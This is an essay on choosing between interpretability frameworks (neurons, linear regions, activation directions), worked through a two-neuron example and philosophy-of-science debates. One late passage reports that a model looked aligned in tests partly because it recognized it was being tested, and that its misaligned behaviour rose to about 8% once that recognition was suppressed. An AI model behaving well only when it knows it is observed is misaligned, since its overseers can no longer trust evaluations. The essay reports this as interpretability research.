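# Criteria for Choosing Between Competing Interpretability Frameworks

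## Why one network can have several exact descriptions

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its mechanistic branch tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding, within their millions or billions of numbers, a set of steps that a person can follow. Researchers first have to choose the basic units in which to state their explanations, and an interpretability framework is such a choice. Some researchers describe a network neuron by neuron. Others describe it through directions in a space of activations, or divide its inputs into regions within which the whole network acts as one simple formula.

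A description of a network is exact if it reproduces the network's output on every input. Different frameworks can give exact descriptions of the same network that look nothing alike, so a researcher who prefers one needs a reason other than accuracy. Even a network with two neurons, which is small enough to work through by hand, can have several exact descriptions.

### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

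A neural network is a function arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, with one entry per neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the weights as the strength and sign of the connections between neurons, and the biases as shifting each neuron's threshold. Training adjusts both automatically, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will do.

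The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common activation function defined by ReLU(t) = max(0, t). It leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise.

For any one input, the values of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the layer has 500 neurons, this vector is a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and the vector's position along the line is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Each neuron has its own direction, along one axis of the space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, and the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

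Researchers can test whether a direction matters to a network by intervening, which means setting some internal quantity to a chosen value and running the rest of the network as usual. In an Anthropic experiment that Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

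Researchers began to look past individual neurons partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

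One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When each concept was rarely present, the overlap caused little interference, and the ReLU could filter much of it out.

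### Three accounts of a two-neuron network

Consider a network that takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden ReLU neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The output y is |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs. Training can produce arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three inputs and six hidden neurons to return the absolute value of each input. The trained network had a "positive side" neuron and a "negative side" neuron for every input, and added their outputs.

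The description by neurons follows the formulas directly. The first neuron measures how far x1 exceeds x2, the second measures how far x2 exceeds x1, and the output is their sum. At most one neuron is on at a time.

The description by regions divides the input space according to which neurons are active. Each ReLU neuron in the first layer has a flat boundary through the input space and is active only on one side of it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) treats the resulting regions, which it calls polytopes, as candidates for the basic unit of description. In the small network, both neurons share one boundary, the line x1 = x2. Where x1 is larger, only the first neuron is active and the network computes x1 − x2. Where x2 is larger, only the second is active and the network computes x2 − x1. On the line itself, neither neuron is active and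 either formula correctly gives zero. The whole network can therefore be described by a two-row table that lists each region with its formula.

Each of those formulas is an affine map, meaning multiplication by fixed numbers followed by addition of a fixed number (here zero). The same holds for ReLU networks of any depth. As *REALM* (2026) explains, once every hidden unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a single affine map on a convex region with flat sides. This is because an "on" neuron multiplies its total by one, an "off" neuron multiplies it by zero, and a chain of affine maps is again an affine map. Many on-off patterns never occur. Two neurons allow four patterns, but in the example no input turns both on. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street gives a larger example, in which eight ReLU neurons over a plane have 256 conceivable patterns but at most 37 can occur.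 Even so, the number of regions grows quickly as neurons are added.

The description by direction is the shortest: the network computes x1 − x2 and returns its absolute value. Up to a constant scale, x1 − x2 is the input's position along the direction (1, −1). The hidden layer carries the same signed quantity as h1 − h2, although neither neuron can hold a negative number on its own. Taking the absolute value is the only nonlinear step in this description. Without it, the description would give −3 on the input (2, 5), where the network outputs 3.

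| Input | By neurons | By regions | By direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3 + 0 = 3 | x1 is larger: 5 − 2 = 3 | position 3, size 3 |
| (2, 5) | ReLU(−3) + ReLU(3) = 0 + 3 = 3 | x2 is larger: 5 − 2 = 3 | position −3, size 3 |

The descriptions agree on every possible input. Let d = x1 − x2. If d is positive or zero, ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) is d + 0; if d is negative, it is 0 + (−d). In both cases the sum is |d|, the same value that the region table and the direction rule give.

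Descriptions that agree on every input can still disagree under an intervention. Suppose the input is (5, 2), so the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the second neuron is then forced to 3 as well. The output becomes 6. Someone who reads the direction as h1 − h2 would get 0 and expect an output of 0, and the region table has no row for this case. No ordinary input puts the network in that state, so all three descriptions remain exact. Exactness as defined here doesn't settle whether a good explanation should also cover such states.

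### Changing the coordinates

A network can have infinitely many exact descriptions even if everyone agrees to read off its activations one coordinate at a time. Suppose that x1 and x2 are themselves the outputs of an earlier layer with no activation function. Turn that plane by 45 degrees, with new coordinates

u = (x1 − x2)/√2

v = (x1 + x2)/√2

and turn the weights of the next layer to match. The first neuron now computes ReLU(√2·u), the second computes ReLU(−√2·u), and v has a weight of zero. The activation vector (5, 2) becomes roughly (2.12, 4.95), the first neuron still receives 3, and the output is still 3. Yet someone who inspected the coordinates singly would find a clean "difference" unit in the rotated network and no such unit in the original.

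Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, gives the general rule. Let h be the activation vector, written as a row, W the weight matrix that multiplies it, and Q any rotation matrix, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation. Then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, so the next layer receives exactly the same numbers as before.

The activations and the weights have to rotate together. If the rotated vector (2.12, 4.95) is used with the old weights, the small network returns 2.83 instead of 3. Han reports a much larger failure in a corrupted language model. After its internal representations were restored, they scored about 0.99 on a measure of similarity that ignores rotation, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still a hundred to ten thousand times higher than the original's. The similarity score doesn't account for the weights that are applied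 to the representations.

ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. On the input (5, 2), the two hidden neurons have totals of 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees before the ReLU makes them about 4.24 and 0. ReLU then leaves them unchanged, so the reverse rotation gives back 3 and −3, and the output is 0 instead of 3. Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates of such a layer a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. A smaller freedom remains, since multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

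In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the large unprivileged space is the residual stream, a running vector that each block of the network reads from and adds its result to. A block can be written as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinearity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for a rotation Q, replacing x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out makes the block return Q F(x). The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and is reapplied after it, so σ receives the same input as in the original block.

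Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether rotating a trained model's residual stream leaves its behavior unchanged. They first replaced the model's normalization step, which rescales the vector before each block, with a version that works the same way in any rotated basis. Then they applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points. With ordinary normalization, the rotated model may be only approximately equivalent to the original.

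The same experiments suggest that residual-stream coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. Some coordinates had values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if training treated all directions alike. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the optimizer, which updates the weights, because it handles each coordinate separately. So a set of coordinates can reflect how a network was trained even if the network's computation doesn't depend on it.

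### Exact and approximate descriptions

The full list of neurons and weights, the full table of linear regions, and every rotated version of a network with matching weights are exact descriptions, but the table is exact only for some activation functions. Many current language models use smooth functions with no sharp switch between on and off. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that use one of these, SiLU. The list of neurons and weights still describes such a model exactly, but a finite table of affine maps can only approximate it.

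The most widely used tool for finding directions is approximate by design. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds the activation vectors of the first from a large learned dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an activation vector x is written as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a dictionary direction of length one, or "feature", and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the given input. The strengths come from a single ReLU layer, f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), with learned weights W_e and learned bias vectors b_d and b_e. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8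 billion activation vectors.

The two-neuron network shows where some of the error comes from. On the input (5, 2), its hidden activation vector is (3, 0). An SAE with the ideal dictionary has one feature along each neuron's axis. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit of strength, the best strength f for the first feature is 2.9, which minimizes (3 − f)² + 0.2f. The reconstruction is then (2.9, 0), from which the network returns 2.9. The dictionary's directions are perfect, so this error comes from the penalty alone. Real dictionaries can also leave out information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) attributes part of the error of smaller SAEs to information that they miss altogether. Adding the error back always recovers the original vector, but then part of the description is a list of numbers with no interpretation.

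Accounts based on directions, neurons or regions can each be exact or approximate. The direction account of |x1 − x2| is exact. *REALM* merges many linear regions into a few on which the network is only approximately affine, because the full set is too large to be practical. An English sentence about when a neuron fires is usually approximate too. Error tends to come from simplifying an account, whatever units it uses. The size of the error can help to choose between approximate accounts, but not between exact ones, which all have zero error.

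### Disputes within a framework and disputes between frameworks

Suppose two people agree to explain the small network neuron by neuron, but one thinks the first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and the other thinks it computes ReLU(x1). On the input (5, 2), the two formulas give 3 and 5, respectively. The neuron's value is 3, which settles the disagreement by ruling out ReLU(x1).

Disagreements within one framework can take longer to settle. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and enumerated the possible explanations. Many different circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections) reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own, and a single circuit often allowed several logical interpretations. The researchers count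 two explanations as incompatible if they share the same goal and simplification strategy but describe different computations or place the same computation in different parts of the network. Explanations with different goals or simplification strategies can coexist.

By that standard, the neuron, region and direction accounts of |x1 − x2| do not compete as the two claims about the first neuron do, because they state the same function in different units. No measurement of the output could show any of them to be false.

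Researchers still argue about which units to use. Black and colleagues ask how to "carve a neural network at the joints", which presumes that such joints exist, even though they accept that the polytope view and the direction view are identical within a single linear region. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". The debate continues in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that most current tools rely on learned features or directions and few on neurons, and argue for reopening the case for neurons.

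Some of the evidence in these arguments depends on prior choices. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one is willing to call a single concept. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated things under one way of sorting inputs may look orderly under another. This makes it hard to rule out a framework just by examining the network.

We already know everything about the two-neuron network's outputs. The sum of two ReLUs, the two-row table and the rule "subtract and return the size" all describe the network correctly, as does every rotated version. Any reason to prefer one description must therefore be something other than correctness.

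## What makes one level of description explain better

Many events can be described accurately both in terms of atoms and in terms of larger things. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over which description explains an event better, and many think the one in terms of larger things can. If they are right, we might also be able to use their reasons to rank the exact descriptions of a network.

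Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A rigid cubical peg, slightly under an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could explain this by treating the peg and board as lattices of atoms, computing every possible trajectory, and deriving that none takes the peg through the round hole. One could also point out that both objects are rigid and that the end of the peg, about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, doesn't fit inside a one-inch circle. Putnam thought the geometric explanation was far better. It picks out the facts that matter, and it would still hold if the peg were made of another rigid material.

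Elliott Sober disagreed in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999). He granted that the geometric explanation covers more pegs but argued that the atomic one gives a deeper account of this peg, and he saw no objective rule for weighing breadth against depth. Much of the later debate is a search for such a rule.

### Real patterns and Marr's levels

Daniel Dennett approached the problem through prediction in *Real Patterns* (1991). One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Five "on" cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict where the glider will be without computing any cells, unless something gets in its way. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than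 a point-by-point listing.

The neuron, region and direction accounts of |x1 − x2| all describe real patterns by this test, because each is much shorter than a list of inputs and outputs. Dennett thought that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own balance of brevity and error, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right.

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels for understanding an information-processing device, using a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the register does, which is add prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop. The level of representation and algorithm covers the notation it uses for numbers, such as decimal or binary, and the procedure it follows, which must suit that notation. The level of implementation covers the gears or circuits that carry out the procedure.

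The two-neuron network returns the distance between its inputs, which is a fact at Marr's computational level. The chip that runs the network belongs to the implementation level. The competing accounts mostly belong to the algorithmic level between them, since "subtract, then drop the sign" and "find the larger input, then subtract the smaller" are different procedures for the same task. Marr's levels help separate questions that people might confuse, but they don't provide a way to rank rival answers at the same level.

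### Causes with just enough detail

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) supplied the example that most later writers use. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. Either the triangle's scarlet color or its redness could be the cause, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so Yablo concluded that the cause is the redness. On his view, a cause must be proportional to its effect, containing as much detail as the effect requires and no more, so being scarlet is too specific and being colored is too general.

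On a strict reading of proportionality, a causal claim with the wrong amount of detail is false. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* illustrates this with a 32-pound picture that falls off a wall. On the strict reading, it is true that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, but false that it fell because it weighed 32 pounds. That seems too harsh, and proportionality is easier to defend as a way of ranking true explanations. Even then, philosophers have had trouble stating the idea clearly and consistently, as Gebharter (2023) observes in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*.

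James Woodward built the most influential general theory, interventionism, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this theory, X causes Y if, under some background conditions, an intervention on X alone would change Y, and the intervention only has to be possible in principle. An explanation gives causal information, and it is better the more "what if things had been different" questions it answers. Woodward also values stability, meaning that a causal relation continues to hold as background conditions change. For instance, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it stretches, but only up to a point.

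Judging explanations only by how many what-if questions they answer favors detailed ones. Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that a microphysical explanation answers more of these questions than a high-level one because it represents more of the features on which an event depends. Woodward later added his own proportionality requirement, which says that a good causal claim should convey the conditions under which the effect would have been different, without distinguishing between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. For a pigeon that pecks at red things, "red or not red" meets this requirement, but "scarlet or not scarlet" does not, because the pigeon still pecks when scarlet is changed to crimson.

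Michael Strevens turned a similar idea into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a detailed causal model that entails the event, then removes or loosens as much as he can while the model still entails it. The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. When a cannonball breaks a window, for example, he removes the gravitational pull of Mars from the model and replaces the ball's exact mass with a range of masses.

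Carl Craver and David Kaplan reached a compatible conclusion as mechanists, philosophers who hold that explaining a system means describing its parts and how they work together. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), they respond to critics who had accused mechanists of wanting as much detail as possible. They argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. For example, explaining why a neuron fires instead of staying silent requires describing the ion channels in its membrane, but not every fact about the atoms in them.

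### The variables problem

All of these proposals need a set of candidate causes to start from. L. R. Franklin-Hall, a philosopher at New York University, argues that interventionists have not said which candidates are acceptable, and that without such a restriction their standards cannot pick out the explanations that scientists consider good. In Woodward's theory, almost anything with at least two possible values can be a variable.

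Her argument uses the example of a car that crashes on a bend at 50 mph. A high-level explanation uses a variable with the values "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". A low-level explanation uses a variable with only the values "50 mph" and "20 mph", where the car would not have crashed at 20. In both cases, changing the variable changes the outcome, and neither variable makes a distinction that is irrelevant to the outcome. Both explanations therefore satisfy the proportionality requirement as stated, so it gives no reason to prefer the high-level one. The same argument applies to the pigeon example, using a variable whose only values are scarlet and blue.

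One repair is to require that the variable's values exhaust the possibilities, which rules out "50 or 20" because cars can also travel at 35. But speed isn't the only thing that can cause a crash. A fully exhaustive variable would have a single value covering all the conditions that lead to a crash, including ice, burst tires and sleepy drivers, and another value for everything else. The explanation would then be that the car crashed because it was in some condition that leads to crashing. Franklin-Hall regards such explanations as virtually vacuous.

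Finally, she asks whether stability could limit the search, so that a good explanation balances exhaustive values against a stable causal relation. She finds that this doesn't recover the explanations scientists give either. Stability does little to limit the search in the car example, because conditions that lead to a crash do so in almost any background circumstances.

The two-neuron network has the same problem. Its output is 3 on both (5, 2) and (2, 5), so the signed difference x1 − x2 distinguishes inputs that produce the same output. Applied strictly, proportionality favors the unsigned distance |x1 − x2|, which is equal to the output. The explanation then becomes "the output was 3 because the distance was 3", which correctly states what the network computes but doesn't explain how.

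Mechanists would reject that explanation because it treats the network as a closed box. But Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that they face a variables problem too. In the textbook explanation of how a nerve cell passes on a signal, receptors bind a chemical messenger, channels open, sodium rushes in, and a wave of electrical change travels down the cell until it releases messengers of its own. Franklin-Hall compares this with an explanation that divides the cell into quarters, in which the messenger changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on down to the release at the far end. No biologist would accept this second explanation, even though every statement in it is true and it has organized parts and real causes.

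She then checks whether the mechanists' own tests rule out quarter-neurons. Craver proposed that a genuine part should be detectable with independent devices, exist outside contrived laboratory conditions and have stable properties, and that scientists should be able to manipulate it to affect something else. A quarter-neuron passes the tests of detection, manipulation and existence. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is at each place, but the scientist who interprets it divides the material into parts.

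Stability looks more promising, but it is hard to decide how much to require. Quarter-neurons qualify if any stability is enough, while requiring the most stable parts would force the explanation down to basic physics, since proteins and membranes fall apart outside a narrow range of conditions. Franklin-Hall considers a compromise in which a part's relevant properties must be stable wherever the cell's behavior is. Quarter-neurons still qualify, because although they change often, the properties that matter for passing on the signal persist as long as the cell keeps passing it on.

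Craver's most sophisticated test, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part can change the behavior of the whole, and that triggering the behavior of the whole can change the part. It doesn't exclude quarter-neurons either.

The same tests would not settle which coordinates to use in a language model's residual stream, because coordinates produced by an arbitrary rotation pass them just as well as the coordinates in which the model was trained. A researcher can measure a rotated coordinate, set it to a new value and watch the output change. Changing the input also changes the coordinate, and the coordinate is present whenever the model runs.

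People tend to conflate two problems when they talk about "levels". Franklin-Hall distinguishes a "zooming error", the wrong amount of detail, from a "carving error", the wrong division into parts. A variable for a car's exact speed is more detailed than one for whether the car exceeds 30 mph. But rotated and unrotated coordinates carry the same information, so a rule about the right amount of detail cannot choose between them. Disputes between interpretability frameworks can involve both kinds of error.

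Many mechanists recommend explaining a system one level down, in terms of its immediate parts rather than their atoms. Franklin-Hall replies that nobody can say what one level down is without first knowing which parts are genuine. She also asks why an explanation should stop there. If describing a system's parts makes an explanation better, describing the parts of those parts ought to make it better still. A researcher who explains a model's answer in terms of features could go on to neurons, then to weights, and eventually to the electronics.

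### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply changes what proportionality requires. Fang and Zhang's *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* defines a proportional cause as one at the highest level that still has determinate intervention effects, meaning that setting the variable to a value has a definite result however the finer details turn out. Total cholesterol is a familiar example of a variable that fails this test. It combines two types of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart, so the effect of setting the total depends on how much of each type it contains.

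This rule does rank the pigeon's causes. Setting the triangle to red has a definite result, and red is more general than scarlet, so the rule selects red. But it can still select too high a level of description. In the two-neuron network, setting the distance to 3 has a definite result, and the distance is more general than the signed difference. The rule therefore leads back to the output under another name unless something else limits the candidates.

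Woodward (2021) reformulates proportionality and argues that talk of levels amounts to local claims about conditional independence. For example, if the temperature and volume of a gas in a container are held fixed, changing the motion of individual molecules makes practically no difference to the pressure. The molecules matter, but someone who knows the temperature and volume can ignore them. Some high-level explanations therefore have an objective basis, because whether the details still matter is a fact about the gas.

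The two-neuron network also has this kind of independence. Once the signed difference is fixed at 3, adding 10 to both inputs doesn't change the output, so a researcher can ignore the separate values of x1 and x2. The researcher can also ignore them once the values of the two hidden neurons are fixed. Conditional independence therefore justifies leaving out the separate inputs, but it doesn't determine whether to describe the hidden layer by neurons or by a direction.

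Strevens tries to prevent empty generality by requiring explanatory models to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways a model could come true must form a connected group of similar causal processes. "Some condition that leads to crashing" lumps together ice and sleepy drivers, so it is not cohesive. In the network, "the distance is 3" covers cases where only the first neuron is on and cases where only the second is. These look like two separate processes, so cohesion seems to favor an explanation that treats them separately, as the region table does. But this depends on how one measures similarity between processes, and someone who thinks in terms of directions could count both as one subtraction with opposite signs.

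One could also leave the choice of parts to scientists. Franklin-Hall considers this and objects that it turns a theory of explanation into a report of what scientists do. Leaving the choice to researchers would help even less in interpretability, where they have no settled practice and disagree about which units to choose.

Franklin-Hall argues that the theories are incomplete, and she thinks every causal theory of explanation needs to solve some version of the variables problem. She does not conclude that high-level explanations are inferior, or that mechanists are wrong to look for causes. The replies support her diagnosis, since each makes progress by adding a restriction on variables, and the restrictions don't all favor the same description of even a very small network.

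### When two descriptions are one theory

If two frameworks are only different notations for the same theory, convenience is the only reason to choose one over the other. A well-studied example is classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form.

Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, and let q be its distance from rest. The Lagrangian form uses position and velocity v:

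L = ½mv² − ½kq²

From this, a standard recipe gives one equation, m × acceleration = −kq. The Hamiltonian form replaces velocity with momentum p:

H = p²/2m + ½kq²

A different method gives two simpler equations, dq/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kq. Setting p = mv converts either version into the other, so they predict the same motion.

Philosophers still disagree over whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are the same theory. Jill North's *The "Structure" of Physics* (2009) argued that the two forms attribute different structures to the world, and that the Hamiltonian form is the better guide because it requires less geometric structure. Erik Curiel's *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian* (2014) defended the Lagrangian form instead. Thomas Barrett's *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* (2019) showed that the answer depends on how one makes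 each formulation precise, since some natural versions are equivalent and others are not.

In the two-neuron network, whether the neuron and direction accounts are equivalent also depends on which states one includes. On ordinary inputs, the two hidden values can be translated into the signed quantity s = h1 − h2 and back without loss, since h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(−s). If only ordinary inputs matter, the two accounts look like one theory in two notations. They are no longer equivalent if one includes states such as the one with both neurons forced to 3, because s is then 0, which translates back to hidden values of 0 and 0.

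A rotation of the residual stream is different, because it can be undone for every possible activation vector, including those that only an intervention could produce. There is therefore a strong case that a network and its rotated copy, with the weights rotated to match, are one theory in two notations. One notation may still be more useful to a researcher. Richard Feynman remarked in *The Character of Physical Law* (1965) that theories with identical predictions can suggest different ideas to someone who wants to extend them. For example, the unusually large coordinate values that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively traced to the optimizer would be hard to see after a random rotation.

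### Explanations for a purpose

Some philosophers deny that there is one best level, because attempts to find it have failed. On a purpose-relative view, explanations answer questions, and different questions call for different levels. Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton said it was because banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Bas van Fraassen made such contrasts central to his account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980).

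The two-neuron network fits this view well. The direction account most clearly explains why swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged. The swap reverses a sign, which the network then drops. The region table best shows the effect of a small increase in x1 near (5, 2), which raises the output by the same amount. Only the neuron account shows what happens if the second neuron breaks. The output is still 3 on (5, 2) but becomes 0 on (2, 5).

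Although the best level of description depends on the purpose, some answers are plainly better than others once the question is fixed. The question also supplies Franklin-Hall's missing restriction by limiting which variables are worth considering. She notes that a mechanism is well defined only relative to some behavior, which people have to pick out. Because purposes differ, no framework is best in general, which is awkward for researchers who want results to accumulate in a common vocabulary.

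Two large laboratories have recently moved toward this view in practice. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that they were turning away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress toward that goal. Then they try the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the model.

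Their main evidence is their own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the team spent much of 2024 on. They measured success by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. They say in retrospect that they didn't know how to interpret this score, because a lower error didn't show what the dictionary was good for. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. SAEs also did poorly at helping to remove knowledge from models. SAEs were useful, though, for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents which people and places it knows facts about.

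In these results, different units work better for different jobs, as a purpose-relative view predicts. The team concludes that SAEs suit open-ended discovery, while a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset around it. In their example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misalignment rate of zero in Anthropic's tests of its conduct, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a single direction linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs did no better than simpler directions.

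A proxy task can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching only models that openly admit to lying. In the comments, a reader raised the broader objection that some of the most important scientific work had no foreseeable use. Newton could hardly have designed a proxy task for mechanics before he had the theory. The team partly accepts this objection and says the field should keep some curiosity-driven research, but that it currently has too much relative to its value.

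A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and on describing what it calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. These are good reasons to change what researchers work on, but they are not evidence that full decomposition, if achieved, would explain worse.

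### Explanatory virtues for networks

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four general conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must be about the network itself and not the wider system around it, refer to real entities within the model, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out false.

Valid explanations can then be better or worse. The pair's Explanatory Virtues Framework collects criteria from Bayesian statistics and from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel and the physicist David Deutsch. They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation E gives to new data. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

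log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data already observed and k(E) measures its complexity. In other words, no small edit makes the explanation better once one subtracts a penalty for complexity.

The definitions are precise enough to apply to exact descriptions. If the data are a network's outputs on known inputs, every exact description gives those outputs a probability of one.

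| Virtue | What it measures | Comparing two exact descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the observed data | Both score 1 |
| Co-explanation | How much better E predicts the data jointly than one at a time | Both score 0 |
| Fruitfulness | Probability of new data | Both score 1 on new inputs, but may differ under interventions |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, length in bits, or shortest program | Can differ |
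| Hard to vary | Local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity | Depends on whether small edits can shorten it and keep it exact |
| Nomologicity | Appeal to general laws about networks | Can differ |

Whether one level of description explains better than another therefore depends mostly on simplicity, general laws, and behavior under interventions. Being hard to vary adds little beyond these criteria. It is also a local condition, so two very different descriptions could both satisfy it.

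Simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can give different answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting entities from measuring the length of a description, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as an entity. For |x1 − x2|, the direction account has one direction and the neuron account has two neurons, but they tie if taking the absolute value counts as an extra component of the direction account.

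The justification also has a problem. The pair define explanatory virtues as reliable signs that an explanation is true. That makes sense for rival hypotheses about what a circuit does, but exact descriptions of a network are all true. If simplicity is a reason to prefer one of them, it must be because simplicity has some other benefit, such as making the description easier to understand or suggesting better predictions about interventions. Requiring explanations to refer to real entities doesn't solve this problem, because which units count as real is part of the dispute.

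The framework is more informative about the methods researchers use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some SAE features have little effect on what the network does next. Researchers can change these features almost freely without losing accuracy, so the explanation is easy to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticize circuit research for treating each circuit separately, even though the same parts are often involved in several tasks. They compare cataloguing all the features in a model to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. Of the methods they assess, they find compact proofs the most promising. These proofs turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about a model's performance.

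### Treating the choice of units as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, put less weight on the virtues of finished explanations than on the steps by which researchers reach them. They draw on neuroscience, where people have argued about single cells and populations of cells for much longer. All their advice rests on a warning that results depend on how one measures. For example, the estimated importance of a component can change with how a researcher corrupts the input.

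Hu and colleagues' first principle is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organized at whichever level their tool gave clear results. In one case, scientists could still tell which task an animal was doing from activity in its prefrontal cortex after they excluded every individually selective neuron, so the information wasn't confined to those cells. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance, but some experiments have found individual neurons that match a recognizable concept and change the network's behavior when manipulated. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking neighboring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should test whether the wider population can do the job without it, and those who find a pattern in the population should test whether a few neurons are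 enough.

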